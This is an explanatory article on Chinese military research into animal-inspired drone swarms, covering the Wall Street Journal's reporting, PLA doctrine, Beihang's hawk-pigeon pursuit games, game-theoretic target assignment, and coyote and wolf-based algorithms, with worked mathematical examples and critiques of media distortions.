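# China's research on drone swarms modelled on hawks, coyotes and other animals

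## What did the Wall Street Journal report?

Chinese engineers with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, write control rules for groups of drones by imitating animals. These include hawks that pick out vulnerable prey, pigeons that dodge the hawks, and packs of coyotes. Much of this work consists of papers, patents and computer simulations. It is part of a larger PLA effort to field drones and ground robots that fight in groups with little human control. The subject drew wide notice in late January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published a long article on it by Josh Chin.

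Sources give different dates for the article. *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that repeats the Journal's headline, gives 24 January. Chin quoted a CSET analyst, Sam Bresnick, in the article. The OECD's *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives 25 January. A Hoover Institution news digest, which names Chin as the author, gives 26 January, which is the print date. Brane Space's *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), a blog post about the paper edition, places the article on page A1 that day under a different headline, "China Plots AI-Driven Military". The 24th was a Saturday and the Journal prints no Sunday edition, so the difference probably reflects the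 usual delay between online and print publication.

Chin drew on patent filings, government tenders (public invitations to bid for a contract) and university research papers, according to BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*. The fullest open summary is Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, and Brane Space quotes several passages directly. Between them they give these main claims:

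- The PLA wants swarms of drones, robot dogs and other autonomous machines that could overwhelm an enemy, or form a defence no enemy can get through, with minimal human input.
- Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing modelled defending drones on hawks and attacking drones on pigeons. Five hawks destroyed five pigeons in 5.3 seconds, and the work earned a patent in April 2024.
- Chinese military-linked organisations have published at least 930 patent filings on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022, against about 60 filings in the United States.
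- Other Chinese researchers have adjusted algorithms after the behaviour of ants, sheep, coyotes and whales.
- China South Industries Group, the state-owned maker of the armed "robot wolves" in Beijing's September 2025 parade, is working on ways to combine them with swarms in the air.

The 5.3 seconds come from a computer simulation, and none of these accounts claims that a real hawk drone has hunted anything. Chin also wrote that the actual use of self-teaching AI by armed forces everywhere, including China's, was "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy", as quoted by Brane Space. Inbox.lv's summary calls the gains from the animal models theoretical. It also cites Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, who says the main difficulty is making such algorithms work on real drones in realistic combat.

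The choice of documents also limits the conclusions. A patent filing shows that somebody wants to own an idea, a tender shows that an office wants to buy something, and a research paper gives a result under chosen assumptions. None of them shows what equipment a PLA unit has. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judged that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has entered the PLA's current forces. Bresnick told Euronews (2026) that the PLA had not fought a war since 1979, so there is no recent combat record to judge by either. BGR, citing the South China Morning Post, is more generous, reporting that some observers suspect the technology is leaving its infancy after PLA demonstrations in which one soldier controlled 200 drones. Those demonstrations are evidence about launching and supervising drones, but they do not directly show whether hawk-based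 rules win fights.

### Beihang and the Seven Sons

Beihang began developing uncrewed aircraft in the early 1960s, when it was called the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, names two of these aircraft: the Changkong-1, a radio-controlled target for gunners and pilots, and the Wuzhen-5, which took reconnaissance photographs from high altitude. Duan Haibin, the professor who led the hawk and pigeon work, told a drone conference in Beijing in July 2025 that Chinese researchers were also trying to copy the eyes of eagles and fruit flies, to help drones interpret what their cameras pick up.

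The university is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven engineering universities that answer to China's industry ministry and have long-standing ties to the arms industry. The other six are the Beijing Institute of Technology, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. In *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs*, an article for the technology site eWeek, Curry (2026) credits the seven with the surge in military patents. That seems too narrow, because the 930 filings, as Inbox.lv and Brane Space both describe them, also come from defence contractors and military institutes. And according to a 2022 Chinese journal article that Ditter cites, the main organisations in swarm research include the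 Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University, the Air Force Engineering University and institutes of the aviation and shipbuilding industries.

China started early with remotely piloted aircraft but came late to swarms. Ditter cites PLA experts who blamed scattered research for leaving the country behind the United States. Ditter says rapid development began in 2021, when the state started to give drones, especially swarms that use AI, higher priority and apparently more money.

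### What makes a group of drones a swarm

In a drone swarm, the aircraft share information and coordinate their own actions. A thousand soldiers each flying one drone by radio make a large drone force but not a swarm, because people still do all the coordinating.

A Chinese expert told Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the state-run Global Times, that the drones in a swarm communicate with each other, share what they find in real time, and adapt to new circumstances, without an operator steering each one or a central controller directing the group. The drones can carry different payloads, so one swarm can do several jobs. The expert said the uncrewed weapons used in the Ukraine war and in the fighting between Israel and Iran were mainly remote-controlled, which means most drones in the news are not swarms by this standard.

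Manufacturers describe swarms in grander terms. Liang (2026) reported in the Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* on a definition released in September 2026 by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned firm that builds swarm systems. The definition is based on "collective emergence", meaning group behaviour that appears in no single member's instructions. For example, a flock of birds can wheel away from a falcon without any bird commanding the turn, because each reacts to its neighbours. Flocks and packs appeal to swarm engineers because they already coordinate without a commander, as a drone swarm must.

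CETC, which has swarms to sell, also conceded that hundreds of drones in the air together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It asked evaluators to consider factors such as survivability, situational awareness and decision-making. The definition also has a weakness, because drones that coordinate have to communicate, and today's swarms do so almost entirely by radio, which an enemy can disrupt. Brane Space reports that this point was also in the Journal's article.

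### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA's interest in swarms follows from its theory of how war is changing. Its writers divide the past into "forms of war", each with its own characteristic technology. Mechanised war gave way to "informatized" war, in which networks and data decide the outcome. According to Ditter, PLA analysts hold that the world has now moved on to "intelligent" or "intelligentized" warfare, driven partly by AI. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, traces the official turn to the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, in which China's National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Informatization had held that place in PLA thinking since the 1990s.

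The label is broad. Defense One (2025) describes a push to combine real-time battlefield awareness with precision strikes and psychological operations. Drones are still an established part of it. China's five-year plan of March 2021 called for "intelligentized weapons and equipment", and a Communist Party news service explained that this modernisation centred on uncrewed platforms, drone swarms and the systems that control them.

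Chin quoted a text of October 2024 in which a group of Chinese military theorists predicted a style of war that runs on algorithms, with uncrewed systems as the main fighting force and swarm operations as "the primary mode of fighting". They also compared AI to gunpowder. China invented gunpowder, but many Chinese believe that other countries then made better use of it as a weapon, so the comparison is partly an argument for not letting the same thing happen with AI.

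The theorists were not out on a limb. A Chinese navy newspaper had already predicted in April 2024, in a translation published by Andrew Erickson (2024), that uncrewed swarm formations would become the primary method of combat, and that weapon systems with a weak centre or none would overturn a model of command with humans at its heart. In March 2026 two months had passed since Chin's article when *PLA Daily*, the military's own newspaper, carried a proposal to win "through quantity" with very large swarms. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, notes that its authors relied on Lanchester's square law, a piece of arithmetic from the First World War era. Suppose side A has A units, each destroying enemies at rate a, and side B has B units with rate b. Then

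dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

and it follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. Strength grows with the square of numbers but only in simple proportion to quality. If 100 drones meet 50 of equal quality, the larger side wins with √(100² − 50²), or about 87, still flying. To hold it to a draw, each of the 50 would have to be four times as good. The law assumes, however, that every surviving unit can find and attack the enemy's remaining units. A hundred drones that cannot share targets will not fight like a hundred, which is presumably why the authors tie their numbers to interconnected, intelligent systems.

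These essays are part of an unsettled professional debate. Ditter found that Chinese specialists largely agreed that uncrewed systems matter, but were still debating the weapons and doctrine with which the PLA would actually fight. Brookings (2020) warned that China's progress depended on solving problems of testing, training and operational concepts. A CSET study of June 2024 found that Chinese experts had several of the same concerns. They doubted that the PLA could keep communications working in a high-intensity war or build AI that it could trust, and they thought its standards for testing and evaluation were too weak. There is therefore good evidence that influential people in the PLA want swarms to be central to how it fights, but less evidence that the PLA knows how to achieve this.

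### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets quickly picked up the Journal's article. The Ground News page *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons with Learning from Hawks, Coyotes* collected seven articles on the story. Second-hand accounts often differed from the original report.

The most common change is in how the simulation is described. BGR, Inbox.lv and Brane Space all call the five-against-five contest a "test". Because all three use the word, it may well be Chin's own, meaning a trial run on a computer, but without mention of a computer it suggests that real aircraft flew. DroneXL (2026), working from BGR's version, called it "controlled testing", and one of its captions described the hawks as the attackers, although they are the defenders in the Beihang model. The Trumpet's *China trains drones to fight like animals* kept the word "simulation" and also discussed Bible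 prophecy.

Most English versions also use "doves" where Beihang uses "pigeons". The birds belong to one family and the name doesn't affect the result, but "hawks and doves" could be confused with a well-known model in evolutionary biology, in which the two names stand for aggressive and peaceable behaviour within one species. Brane Space made a larger error, describing the engineers as "using actual hawks". Curry attributed evasion to the coyotes, although the pigeons do this in the Journal's account.

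The OECD's entry is the most consequential distortion, because researchers and officials may treat such a database as a record of events. Its text, labelled "AI generated", describes the swarms as "actively tested and deployed". The entry lists the story as an AI incident rather than a hazard, the milder category, on the grounds of a "direct link to harm". But the summaries of Chin's article describe no attack or victim.

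Two accounts also give nearly opposite descriptions of how the technology works. The newsletter SavvyMonk said the hawks follow no rules for hunting and had taught themselves by practising against increasingly evasive prey. Inbox.lv's summary describes the animal-based algorithms as rules of action and reaction for large numbers of drones.

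## How does the hawk-versus-pigeon simulation work?

Inbox.lv's description of the technology fits Beihang's papers and patents better than SavvyMonk's does. Engineers wrote the rules for how the hawks hunt and the pigeons flock, and in several versions a search program then picks from a limited set of options. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan et al., 2023) describes the version that looks closest to the contest in the Journal's article. Ruan and colleagues worked at Beihang and at the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen.

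### A chase with a target in it

Ruan and colleagues treat the fight as a target-attacker-defender game. Attackers try to reach a target, such as a base, and defenders try to intercept them first. In a plain chase, a faster pursuer with enough fuel will eventually catch its quarry, but here a defender loses if it catches the attacker after the bomb has fallen. A straight line to the target is the attacker's quickest route but also the easiest to predict, and every dodge gives the defender more time.

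The simulated drones have six degrees of freedom, meaning they can move along three axes and rotate about three. Rules for flocking and hunting normally produce an acceleration for a moving point, but a real aircraft has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The Beihang group therefore derived a converter that turns this acceleration into commands the aircraft model can carry out.

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a Pentagon-funded report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, studies almost the same contest, with "guards", "bandits" and "high-value assets" in place of Beihang's hawks, pigeons and base. Its aircraft are modelled more crudely than Beihang's. They fly at constant speed in two dimensions and can only turn left or right, up to a maximum rate. But Allen states the assumptions in full, which makes the report useful for comparison.

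### How the pigeons and hawks steer

The pigeons' rules come from the way a flock flies home, with the target in the place of home. Exact equations vary from paper to paper, but flocking models commonly give drone i an acceleration of the form

aᵢ = w₁sᵢ + w₂mᵢ + w₃cᵢ + w₄gᵢ

Here sᵢ points away from neighbours that are too close, mᵢ brings the drone's velocity into line with its neighbours', cᵢ points to the middle of the group and gᵢ points to the target. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts. A large w₄ makes the drones rush at the base and the flock string out, while large w₂ and w₃ keep the drones together and tend to make them arrive later.

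This differs slightly from the Journal's account, in which the attackers' skill at evasion is modelled on pigeons. Ruan and colleagues describe their attackers' behaviour as group homing. A model can include both homing and evasion, since a fifth term pointing away from the nearest hawk would make the drones dodge.

Each hawk has to select a target and a route to it. According to the Journal, the hawks attack the most vulnerable aircraft. If they followed only that rule and all five rated the same pigeon as weakest, all five would chase it and the other four pigeons would fly on to the base. Any method of this kind therefore also needs a way to spread the defenders out.

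Allen's method gives 1 point for the first guard sent after a bandit, 0.1 for a second guard on the same bandit and 0.01 for a third. It deducts up to 0.25 of a point from each pairing, depending on the distance. The program then searches for the assignment with the highest total. Moving a spare guard to a bandit that nobody is chasing gains 0.9 of a point and loses at most 0.25 to distance, so if there are enough guards, the program covers every bandit before it sends a second guard after any of them.

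Allen's simpler tactics steer each guard towards its bandit's current position. In the last moments, all the tactics switch to proportional navigation, a long-established rule for guided missiles, in which the guard turns in proportion to how fast the line of sight to the bandit is rotating. This aims to keep the bandit's bearing constant as the distance shrinks, which puts the two on a collision course. Sailors watch for the same constant bearing to avoid hitting other ships.

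Ruan and colleagues based both the choice of prey and the pursuit on how hawks hunt. They also made the decisions distributed, so no central commander assigns prey, and they say this is why the method can handle large swarms.

### The victory zone

Whether the defenders can win depends heavily on starting positions. Ruan and colleagues analyse this by plotting interception times as isochrones, lines that join points with equal times. The isochrones show the "victory zone", the region from which a side can win.

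In an invented example, an attacker is 600 m from a base and flying straight at it at 20 m/s, so it would arrive in 30 s. At that moment, a defender leaves the base and flies straight at the attacker at 30 m/s. The gap closes at 50 m/s, so the two meet after 600/50 = 12 s, when the defender is 30 × 12 = 360 m from the base.

Turning doesn't get the attacker any closer to the base, provided that both aircraft can change direction instantly and the defender always responds correctly. The attacker can reach a point first only if its distance to that point, divided by 20, is less than the defender's distance divided by 30. The points where the two times are equal form a circle, called a circle of Apollonius, with a radius of 720 m and its centre 1,080 m from the base, beyond the attacker. The attacker can get first to any point inside the circle, but to none outside it. The circle comes closest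 to the base at 1,080 − 720 = 360 m, which is the meeting point from before.

The defender can start anywhere within 900 m of the base and still get there first, because it can cover 900 m in the 30 s the attacker needs to arrive. For this one attacker, that disc is the defender's victory zone, and its edge is the 30-second isochrone. If the defender takes off from the base 10 s late, the attacker is 400 m away, and they meet 240 m from the base. Each second of delay brings the meeting point 12 m closer to the base.

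*Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024) puts this kind of reasoning into a more general mathematical form, in three dimensions. Its model is a differential game, in which the players steer continuously and differential equations describe their motion. The model centres on a value function, which gives the outcome from any position if both sides play as well as possible.

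The 600 m example has a simple one. Put the attacker x metres from the base and the defender y metres out on the same line. They will meet at a distance of

V = 0.6x + 0.4y

At the start, x is 600 and y is 0, so V is 360. Each second, the attacker's flight reduces x by 20, which lowers V by 12, and the defender's flight increases y by 30, which raises V by 12. V therefore stays at 360 as long as both sides play well. It falls if the defender wastes time and rises if the attacker does.

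The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation states this property for differential games in general. For a game like this one, it requires that the rate of change of V be zero when the attacker picks the motion that makes it smallest and the defender picks the motion that makes it largest. Tong, Duan and Wei proved that their value function satisfies the equation, so a saddle-point strategy exists, meaning a pair of plans where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. The proof applies to the model and doesn't show whether a real drone can turn tightly enough, or has the sensors, to follow the plan.

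With many aircraft, the harder problem is deciding which defender chases which attacker. If each of 50 defenders can go after any one of 50 attackers, there are 50⁵⁰ possible assignments, or about 9 × 10⁸⁴. If each side forms five groups, and each group of defenders takes on one group of attackers, there are only 5⁵ = 3,125, which any computer can check one by one. Tong, Duan and Wei used a grouping strategy of this general kind to assign tasks. The contest in the Journal's article, with five hawks and five pigeons, also has only 3,125 possible assignments, so success at that size is weak evidence of how a fight between hundreds would go.

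In *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making*, He, Huo and colleagues (2022) use a "situation function" to determine which team attacks and which defends, so roles can change, whereas the target-defence papers fix them at the start. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously studied combat decisions in terms of predator and prey. That is odd, because two of the co-authors, Duan and Wei, were already named on a patent application for a hawk-pigeon combat game.

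### From scene to payoff to mixed strategy

That application has the number CN112269396A and dates from January 2021. In it, Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), the contest is between a red and a blue swarm of 50 drones each. Blue searches for red's single base and tries to strike it, and red tries to stop blue. The method has six steps:

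1. Set up the battlefield, with the two swarms and the base.
2. Apply motion control, which moves the drones of each swarm during the confrontation.
3. Define the attacking and defending strategies on the hawk-pigeon model.
4. Calculate the payoff matrix, which scores every combination of a red strategy and a blue one.
5. Solve the matrix for each side's mixed strategy.
6. Output the result of the confrontation.

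The application combines two kinds of control that a swarm needs at the same time. Motion control keeps the drones flying properly from moment to moment, and the game in steps 3 to 5 sets their goals.

Another invented example illustrates steps 4 and 5. Suppose the defenders can guard either the north or the south side of a base, and the attackers can come from either side. The table gives the number of attackers the defenders expect to destroy.

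| | Attack from the north | Attack from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the north | 3 | 1 |
| Guard the south | 0 | 2 |

If the defenders always guard the north, the attackers will learn to come from the south, and the defenders will destroy only 1. If they always guard the south, the attackers will come from the north and lose nothing. The defenders do better with a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. Let p be the probability of guarding the north. Against a northern attack the defenders expect 3p kills, and against a southern one p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. They are safest where the two are equal:

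3p = 2 − p, so p = 1/2

The defenders then expect 1.5 kills whichever direction the attackers choose, a figure game theorists call the value of the game. The attackers can calculate their best plan in the same way. If they come from the north with probability q, the defenders expect 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q kills from guarding the north and 2(1 − q) = 2 − 2q from guarding the south. These are equal at q = 1/4, so the attackers should come from the north a quarter of the time and from the south three quarters of the time, which limits their expected losses to 1.5. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

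The best plan depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose the defenders overestimate the top left entry, and guarding the north against a northern attack actually destroys 1 attacker, not 3. They should then always guard the north, which guarantees destroying 1 attacker. If they keep tossing a coin against attackers who know the true figures, they will destroy only 0.5 attackers on average, a third of what they expected.

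In Beihang's work, the entries come from a formula. In *Decision-making of multi-UAV combat game via enhanced competitive learning pigeon-inspired optimization*, for instance, Lei and Duan (2024) calculate them from a "situation assessment" between the opposing drones. Such assessments usually score factors like distance, angle, height and speed. An enemy drone with an unexpected weapon or a better battery could make these scores wrong, and the equilibrium, though calculated exactly, would then not apply to the real fight.

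Beihang University ran its example in MATLAB 2019b, a standard program for engineering calculations, on an Intel i7-9750, an ordinary laptop processor, with 8 GB of memory. Simulating a hundred drones therefore does not require a supercomputer. The program might still run too slowly on a laptop to steer aircraft, and in a real fight its inputs would come from radios and cameras.

### Pigeons that search for answers

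Larger payoff matrices have to be solved by computer, and Duan's group usually does this with its own method, pigeon-inspired optimisation. Each "pigeon" in this method is a candidate answer to a mathematical problem, such as a set of probabilities for a mixed strategy, rather than an attacking drone. The method adjusts a group of these candidates in search of a better one. Duan and a co-author, Qiao, introduced it in 2014 to plan flight paths for aerial robots.

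The search has two phases, named after two things that pigeons are thought to use to find home. In the map-and-compass phase, every candidate x keeps some of its previous movement v and heads towards the best answer found so far:

v(t) = v(t−1)·e^(−Rt) + r·(x_best − x(t−1))

x(t) = x(t−1) + v(t)

R is a constant that makes the old movement fade over time, and r is a random number between 0 and 1, which stops all the candidates from taking the same path. In the landmark phase, the program repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates and moves the rest towards their common centre, giving more weight to the better ones, so a search that starts wide gradually narrows. Like other metaheuristics, it is not guaranteed to find the best answer, because all the candidates can settle on one that is only better than those nearby.

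*Coordinated target defense for multi-UAVs based on exponentially averaged momentum pigeon-inspired optimization*, a paper from Beihang's own journal, applies the method to a three-dimensional relative of the Apollonius problem. The program looks for the best point to aim at and penalises candidates that break the geometrical constraints. The flock has 20 pigeons. The settings list 100 iterations for the map-and-compass phase and 120 for the landmark phase, while the two methods used for comparison, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, get 120 in all. The landmark figure probably includes the first 100 iterations, since otherwise the pigeon method would have had nearly twice as many as the other two.

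Lei and Duan apply a refined version to the payoff matrices, which means turning the search for a Nash equilibrium into the minimisation of a single number. A common way is to add up how much each side could gain by changing its own plan. In the north-south example, suppose the defenders always guard the north and the attackers toss a coin. The defenders expect 2 kills and can't improve on that, since guarding the south would give them 1. The attackers could cut their losses from 2 to 1 by always coming from the south. The total is 0 + 1 = 1. At the equilibrium it is 0, so the pigeons search for the combination of plans that brings it to 0.

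The word "learning" in the title refers to the search. Competitive-learning methods of this kind typically pair off candidates and move the worse of each pair towards the better one. Lei and Duan added a strengthened form of this to make the flock less likely to get stuck. They reported that their method did better than the basic pigeon method and three kinds of particle swarm optimisation.

The result is limited because all four rivals were also metaheuristics. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in the north-south example, linear programming gives the exact equilibrium, as it has since the 1940s. Heuristic search is easier to justify in games where the two sides have separate payoffs, which are harder to solve. A comparison with an exact solver would have been more informative than one with a fourth swarm method.

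Another Beihang University patent application, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster confrontation control method* (CN112783209A, May 2021), uses competitive learning to assign targets. The method again has six steps: set up the scene, model the motion, model target allocation as a dynamic game, write a cost function for the allocation, build the competitive pigeon search, and output the result. According to the application, the method offers low design cost, stability and real-time performance.

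In the version developed by Duan's colleagues, a grouping rule modelled on hawks divides the swarms into sub-groups, and an assessment of each sub-group's position against the others guides the allocation. The drones work out their own movements, but the allocation is centralised, unlike in the distributed scheme of Ruan and colleagues. The program switches between movement and allocation when a threshold is crossed. Because a person or computer must collect all the drones' positions and send each drone its orders, the swarm depends even more on its radio links.

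### What do the 5.3 seconds measure?

The conditions behind the Journal's figure should be in the April 2024 patent, but I could not identify it. Inbox.lv's summary gives the month but no patent number. The two Beihang applications with the closest titles both date from 2021. The final A in CN112269396A marks it as a published application, whereas a granted Chinese patent has a number ending in B. Grants often come years after publication, so the office could in principle have granted this one in April 2024. But its example has ten times as many drones on each side, and nothing links it to 5.3 seconds. A later application based on the 2023 paper would fit the date at least as well. Either match would be a guess without a document that contains both the date and the result.

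All five pigeons were gone within 5.3 s. At an assumed closing speed of 40 m/s, a hawk could close a gap of only 212 m in that time, about the length of two football pitches. At the speeds in the invented example, it could close 265 m in a head-on approach at 50 m/s, but only 53 m from behind, where it gains 10 m/s on the pigeon. Some pigeons were presumably caught before 5.3 s and so started closer still.

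Unless the simulated drones were very fast, then, the fight began with the two sides within a few hundred metres of each other. Much of the work of air defence comes before that, in detecting the attackers, recognising them as hostile and getting the defenders into the air. In the 600 m example, a single defender that took off at once needed 12 s to deal with a single attacker. The hawks' time may therefore depend more on where the programmers placed them than on how well they hunt.

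The result also depends on how the simulation defines a kill. Simulations like this usually count one when a defender comes within a set distance of an attacker. If that distance were 50 m in the 600 m example, the interception would take 11 s instead of 12. Simulated kills are also often certain, whereas real interceptors sometimes miss, and their warheads or nets can fail. If each interception had an 80% chance of success, the chance of five in a row succeeding at the first attempt would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

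Allen states that every guard receives the position, heading and speed of every other guard and every bandit. The simulated bandits do not react to the guards, even when making evasive manoeuvres. Allen also assumes that guards fly faster than bandits. Each of these assumptions helps the defence, and they are common in simulated swarm combat, where opponents tend to adapt poorly. If Beihang's pigeons had similar handicaps, a quick win for the hawks would be unsurprising.

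When there are several bases to defend, a defender may also not know which one an attacker is heading for, and a hawk that guesses wrong may have left its victory zone before it finds out. *Hawk-rabbit game architecture for unmanned aerial vehicle swarm multi-target defense* (Yue and Zhang, 2025) addresses this by scoring each pairing of defender and attacker as a range, because the score depends on the attacker's target. An auction then assigns defenders to the most threatening attackers, and a second stage keeps reassigning the rest. Yue and Zhang report more efficient pursuit in simulation than in the hawk-pigeon game, so by late 2025 other researchers were already using Beihang's method as a benchmark.

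It is also unclear whether 5.3 s is the time of one run or an average over many. One run would show very little, because one success in one random trial is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. To show with the same confidence that the hawks win at least 95% of the time, the engineers would need 59 wins in a row from varied starting positions. Ruan and colleagues did compare their method with other target-attacker-defender methods in several scenarios, and reported that it did better on win rate, number of captures and activity time. Those comparisons are more informative than the 5.3 s figure because every method was given the same test.

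Allen's results suggest how large an advantage better tactics give. Allen used Monte Carlo trials, which repeat a simulation many times with random variations, and counted how often the guards intercepted every bandit. The baseline guards planned against bandits with fixed behaviour, while the game-theoretic guards planned against bandits that would make the best possible reply. When the bandits could manoeuvre evasively, the baseline guards succeeded in 94.6% of trials and the game-theoretic guards in 96.8%. Allen put the probability that the game-theoretic tactics were better at 99.9%.

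That is a gain of 22 successful defences in every thousand. It removes about 41% of the failures, which matters to anyone in the base, but the simpler guards already stopped the whole attack more than nine times in ten. A comparable test of Beihang's hawks would use many varied runs and compare how often they stopped every pigeon with how often five defenders did so by simply chasing the nearest one.

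## What do coyotes, wolves and hawks contribute to the algorithms?

Swarm research uses animals in two ways, which news reports tend to mix up. Some engineers take a behavioural rule from an animal and have a drone follow it in flight, such as lining up with its neighbours or taking a place in a ring around a target. Others take little more than the name. They write a search procedure, call its candidate answers wolves or coyotes, and run it on a computer that may be far from any drone. Beihang's work uses pigeons in both ways, as the source of the attackers' flocking rules and of the name "pigeon-inspired optimisation". Wolves are also used in both ways, but the coyotes in the published work are only candidate answers.

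### Coyotes as candidate answers

Pierezan and Coelho had no military purpose in mind when they introduced the coyote optimisation algorithm in 2018. *New nature-inspired metaheuristics*, a doctoral thesis, applied a version of it to running a gas turbine at a Brazilian power station and also presented an optimiser named after the white-faced capuchin monkey. A review, *Advances in coyote optimization algorithm* (2023), lists uses in image processing, wireless networks and electricity supply.

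Each coyote is a list of numbers describing one possible answer to a problem. According to van der Spoel (2024), in *Illuminating the EC-bestiary*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, the procedure runs like this:

1. The program scatters 200 coyotes at random over the possible answers and sorts them into packs of five to ten.
2. In each pack, it finds the alpha, which is the coyote with the best answer, and the "cultural tendency", which is the median of the pack's answers, taken separately for each number.
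3. It proposes a move for every coyote, based on the alpha and the tendency, and keeps the move only if the new answer is better.
4. Each pack produces one pup, which takes some of its numbers from its parents and some at random. The pup replaces an old coyote with a poor answer.
5. Now and then a coyote leaves its pack and joins another, taking its answer along.
6. Every coyote gets older, and the program goes back to step 2.

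For a coyote at x, the move in step 3 is

x_new = x + r₁(α − a) + r₂(m − b)

where α is the alpha, m is the cultural tendency, a and b are two members of the pack picked at random, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

For an invented example, suppose a planner has to decide how many kilometres a drone should swing out to the right of a straight line at two points on its way, to keep clear of a radar. Each coyote is then a pair of numbers (x, y). Let the cost of a route be (x − 3)² + (y − 1)², which makes (3, 1) the best route. The program has no access to this formula and can only get the cost of one route at a time. One pack looks like this:

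| Coyote | x | y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 26 |

A is the alpha. The median x is 2 and the median y is 3, so the cultural tendency is (2, 3), a route that no coyote in the pack holds. To move E, the program picks B and C at random. If both random numbers come out at 0.5, then

E_new = (4, 6) + 0.5[(2, 1) − (0, 4)] + 0.5[(2, 3) − (5, 3)] = (3.5, 4.5)

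The cost falls from 26 to 12.5, so E moves. If the program then tried to move A the same way, with B and E as the random picks, it would propose (2, −2). That route would have a cost of 10 instead of 1, so A would stay where it is.

The move doesn't represent hunting or prey and closely resembles differential evolution, a method from the 1990s that also adds scaled differences between candidates and keeps only improvements. The packs are more distinctive. In a pack of n, each coyote has a 0.005n² chance of leaving, which is 12.5% in a pack of five and 98% in a pack of fourteen, the largest the program allows.

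Two engineers who both report using "the coyote algorithm" may have run different programs. Van der Spoel found that the original paper gives the chance of a coyote leaving its pack but not how it chooses the next one, and had to try two possibilities. MEALPY, a widely available library of such algorithms, uses the mean of the pack where the original uses the median. In the example above, that would change the cultural tendency from (2, 3) to (2.4, 2.8).

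### Coyotes in a drone's route planner

*UAV offline path planning based on self-adaptive coyote optimization algorithm* (Chen and Meng, 2022) applies the method to drones. "Offline" means that the computer works out the whole route before take-off. Chen was a master's student working on drone routes, and Meng was a professor of mission planning and guidance. They added four operators, which are different ways of moving a coyote, and a mechanism that learns during the search which operator to use. They also added Lévy flights, in which most steps are short but a few are very long, so that the search can escape a dead end.

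They compared this self-adaptive version with the plain one and three other metaheuristics on 30 standard mathematical functions, then tried it on simulated routes. Its average result was better than the plain version's on 25 functions, equal on one, and worse on the four below, where lower numbers are better.

| Test function | Self-adaptive coyotes | Plain coyotes | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
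| 1 | 0.00000011 | 0.0000000000025 | 177,000,000 |
| 2 | 232,992 | 70,013 | 4,362 |
| 3 | 263,049 | 86,812 | 5,159 |
| 12 | 2,047 | 476 | 14,800,000 |

The loss on the first function hardly matters, because both results are so close to zero that the difference would not be noticeable in route planning. The results on the second and third are more worrying, because the improved version did about three times worse than the version it was meant to improve and more than 50 times worse than particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995.

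Chen and Meng's table also contains mistakes. On five functions, the ranks do not match the averages beside them. On the second function, for example, the self-adaptive version had the worst average of the five methods, but the table ranks it fourth. With the ranks corrected, its mean rank is 1.40 instead of 1.30. It still ranks first, well ahead of the plain version at 2.27, so the overall finding stands.

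Longer routes are a harder test because each waypoint in three dimensions adds three numbers to the answer, so a route with ten waypoints needs 30. Van der Spoel tested the plain algorithm on 24 functions, with five runs each. It beat BIPOP-CMA-ES, a leading general-purpose method, when the answer had two or five numbers, but fell behind as answers got longer. With 40 numbers, it did worse than random guessing early in the search, though it remained strong on a few functions. On one function, all the packs settled on the same wrong answer, which keeping them separate is supposed to prevent. Chen and Meng reported that their version handled route problems of different sizes, and their extra operators may have helped.

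All of this work is optimisation. Each coyote in Chen and Meng's algorithm represents a possible route, and none of the summaries of Chin's article describes a drone or robot that pursues a target the way a coyote would, though somebody may have built one without publishing it.

### A ring of wolves

The grey wolf optimiser, another search procedure, came last of the five methods in Chen and Meng's comparison. Beihang University's 2019 patent application, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster air combat method based on wolf roundup behavior* (CN110069076A), instead treats drones as wolves and directs where they fly. Duan is one of its twelve inventors, and it appeared 18 months before the hawk-pigeon application.

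The program first calculates how much of a threat the opposing aircraft pose. It then works out a pattern of encirclement, converts it into a formation, and steers the drones into place. In the worked example, seven drones surround three targets in a ring with a radius of 50 m. Each target detects any drone within 60 m and tries to escape under a "repulsive potential field", a mathematical push away from the drones around it.

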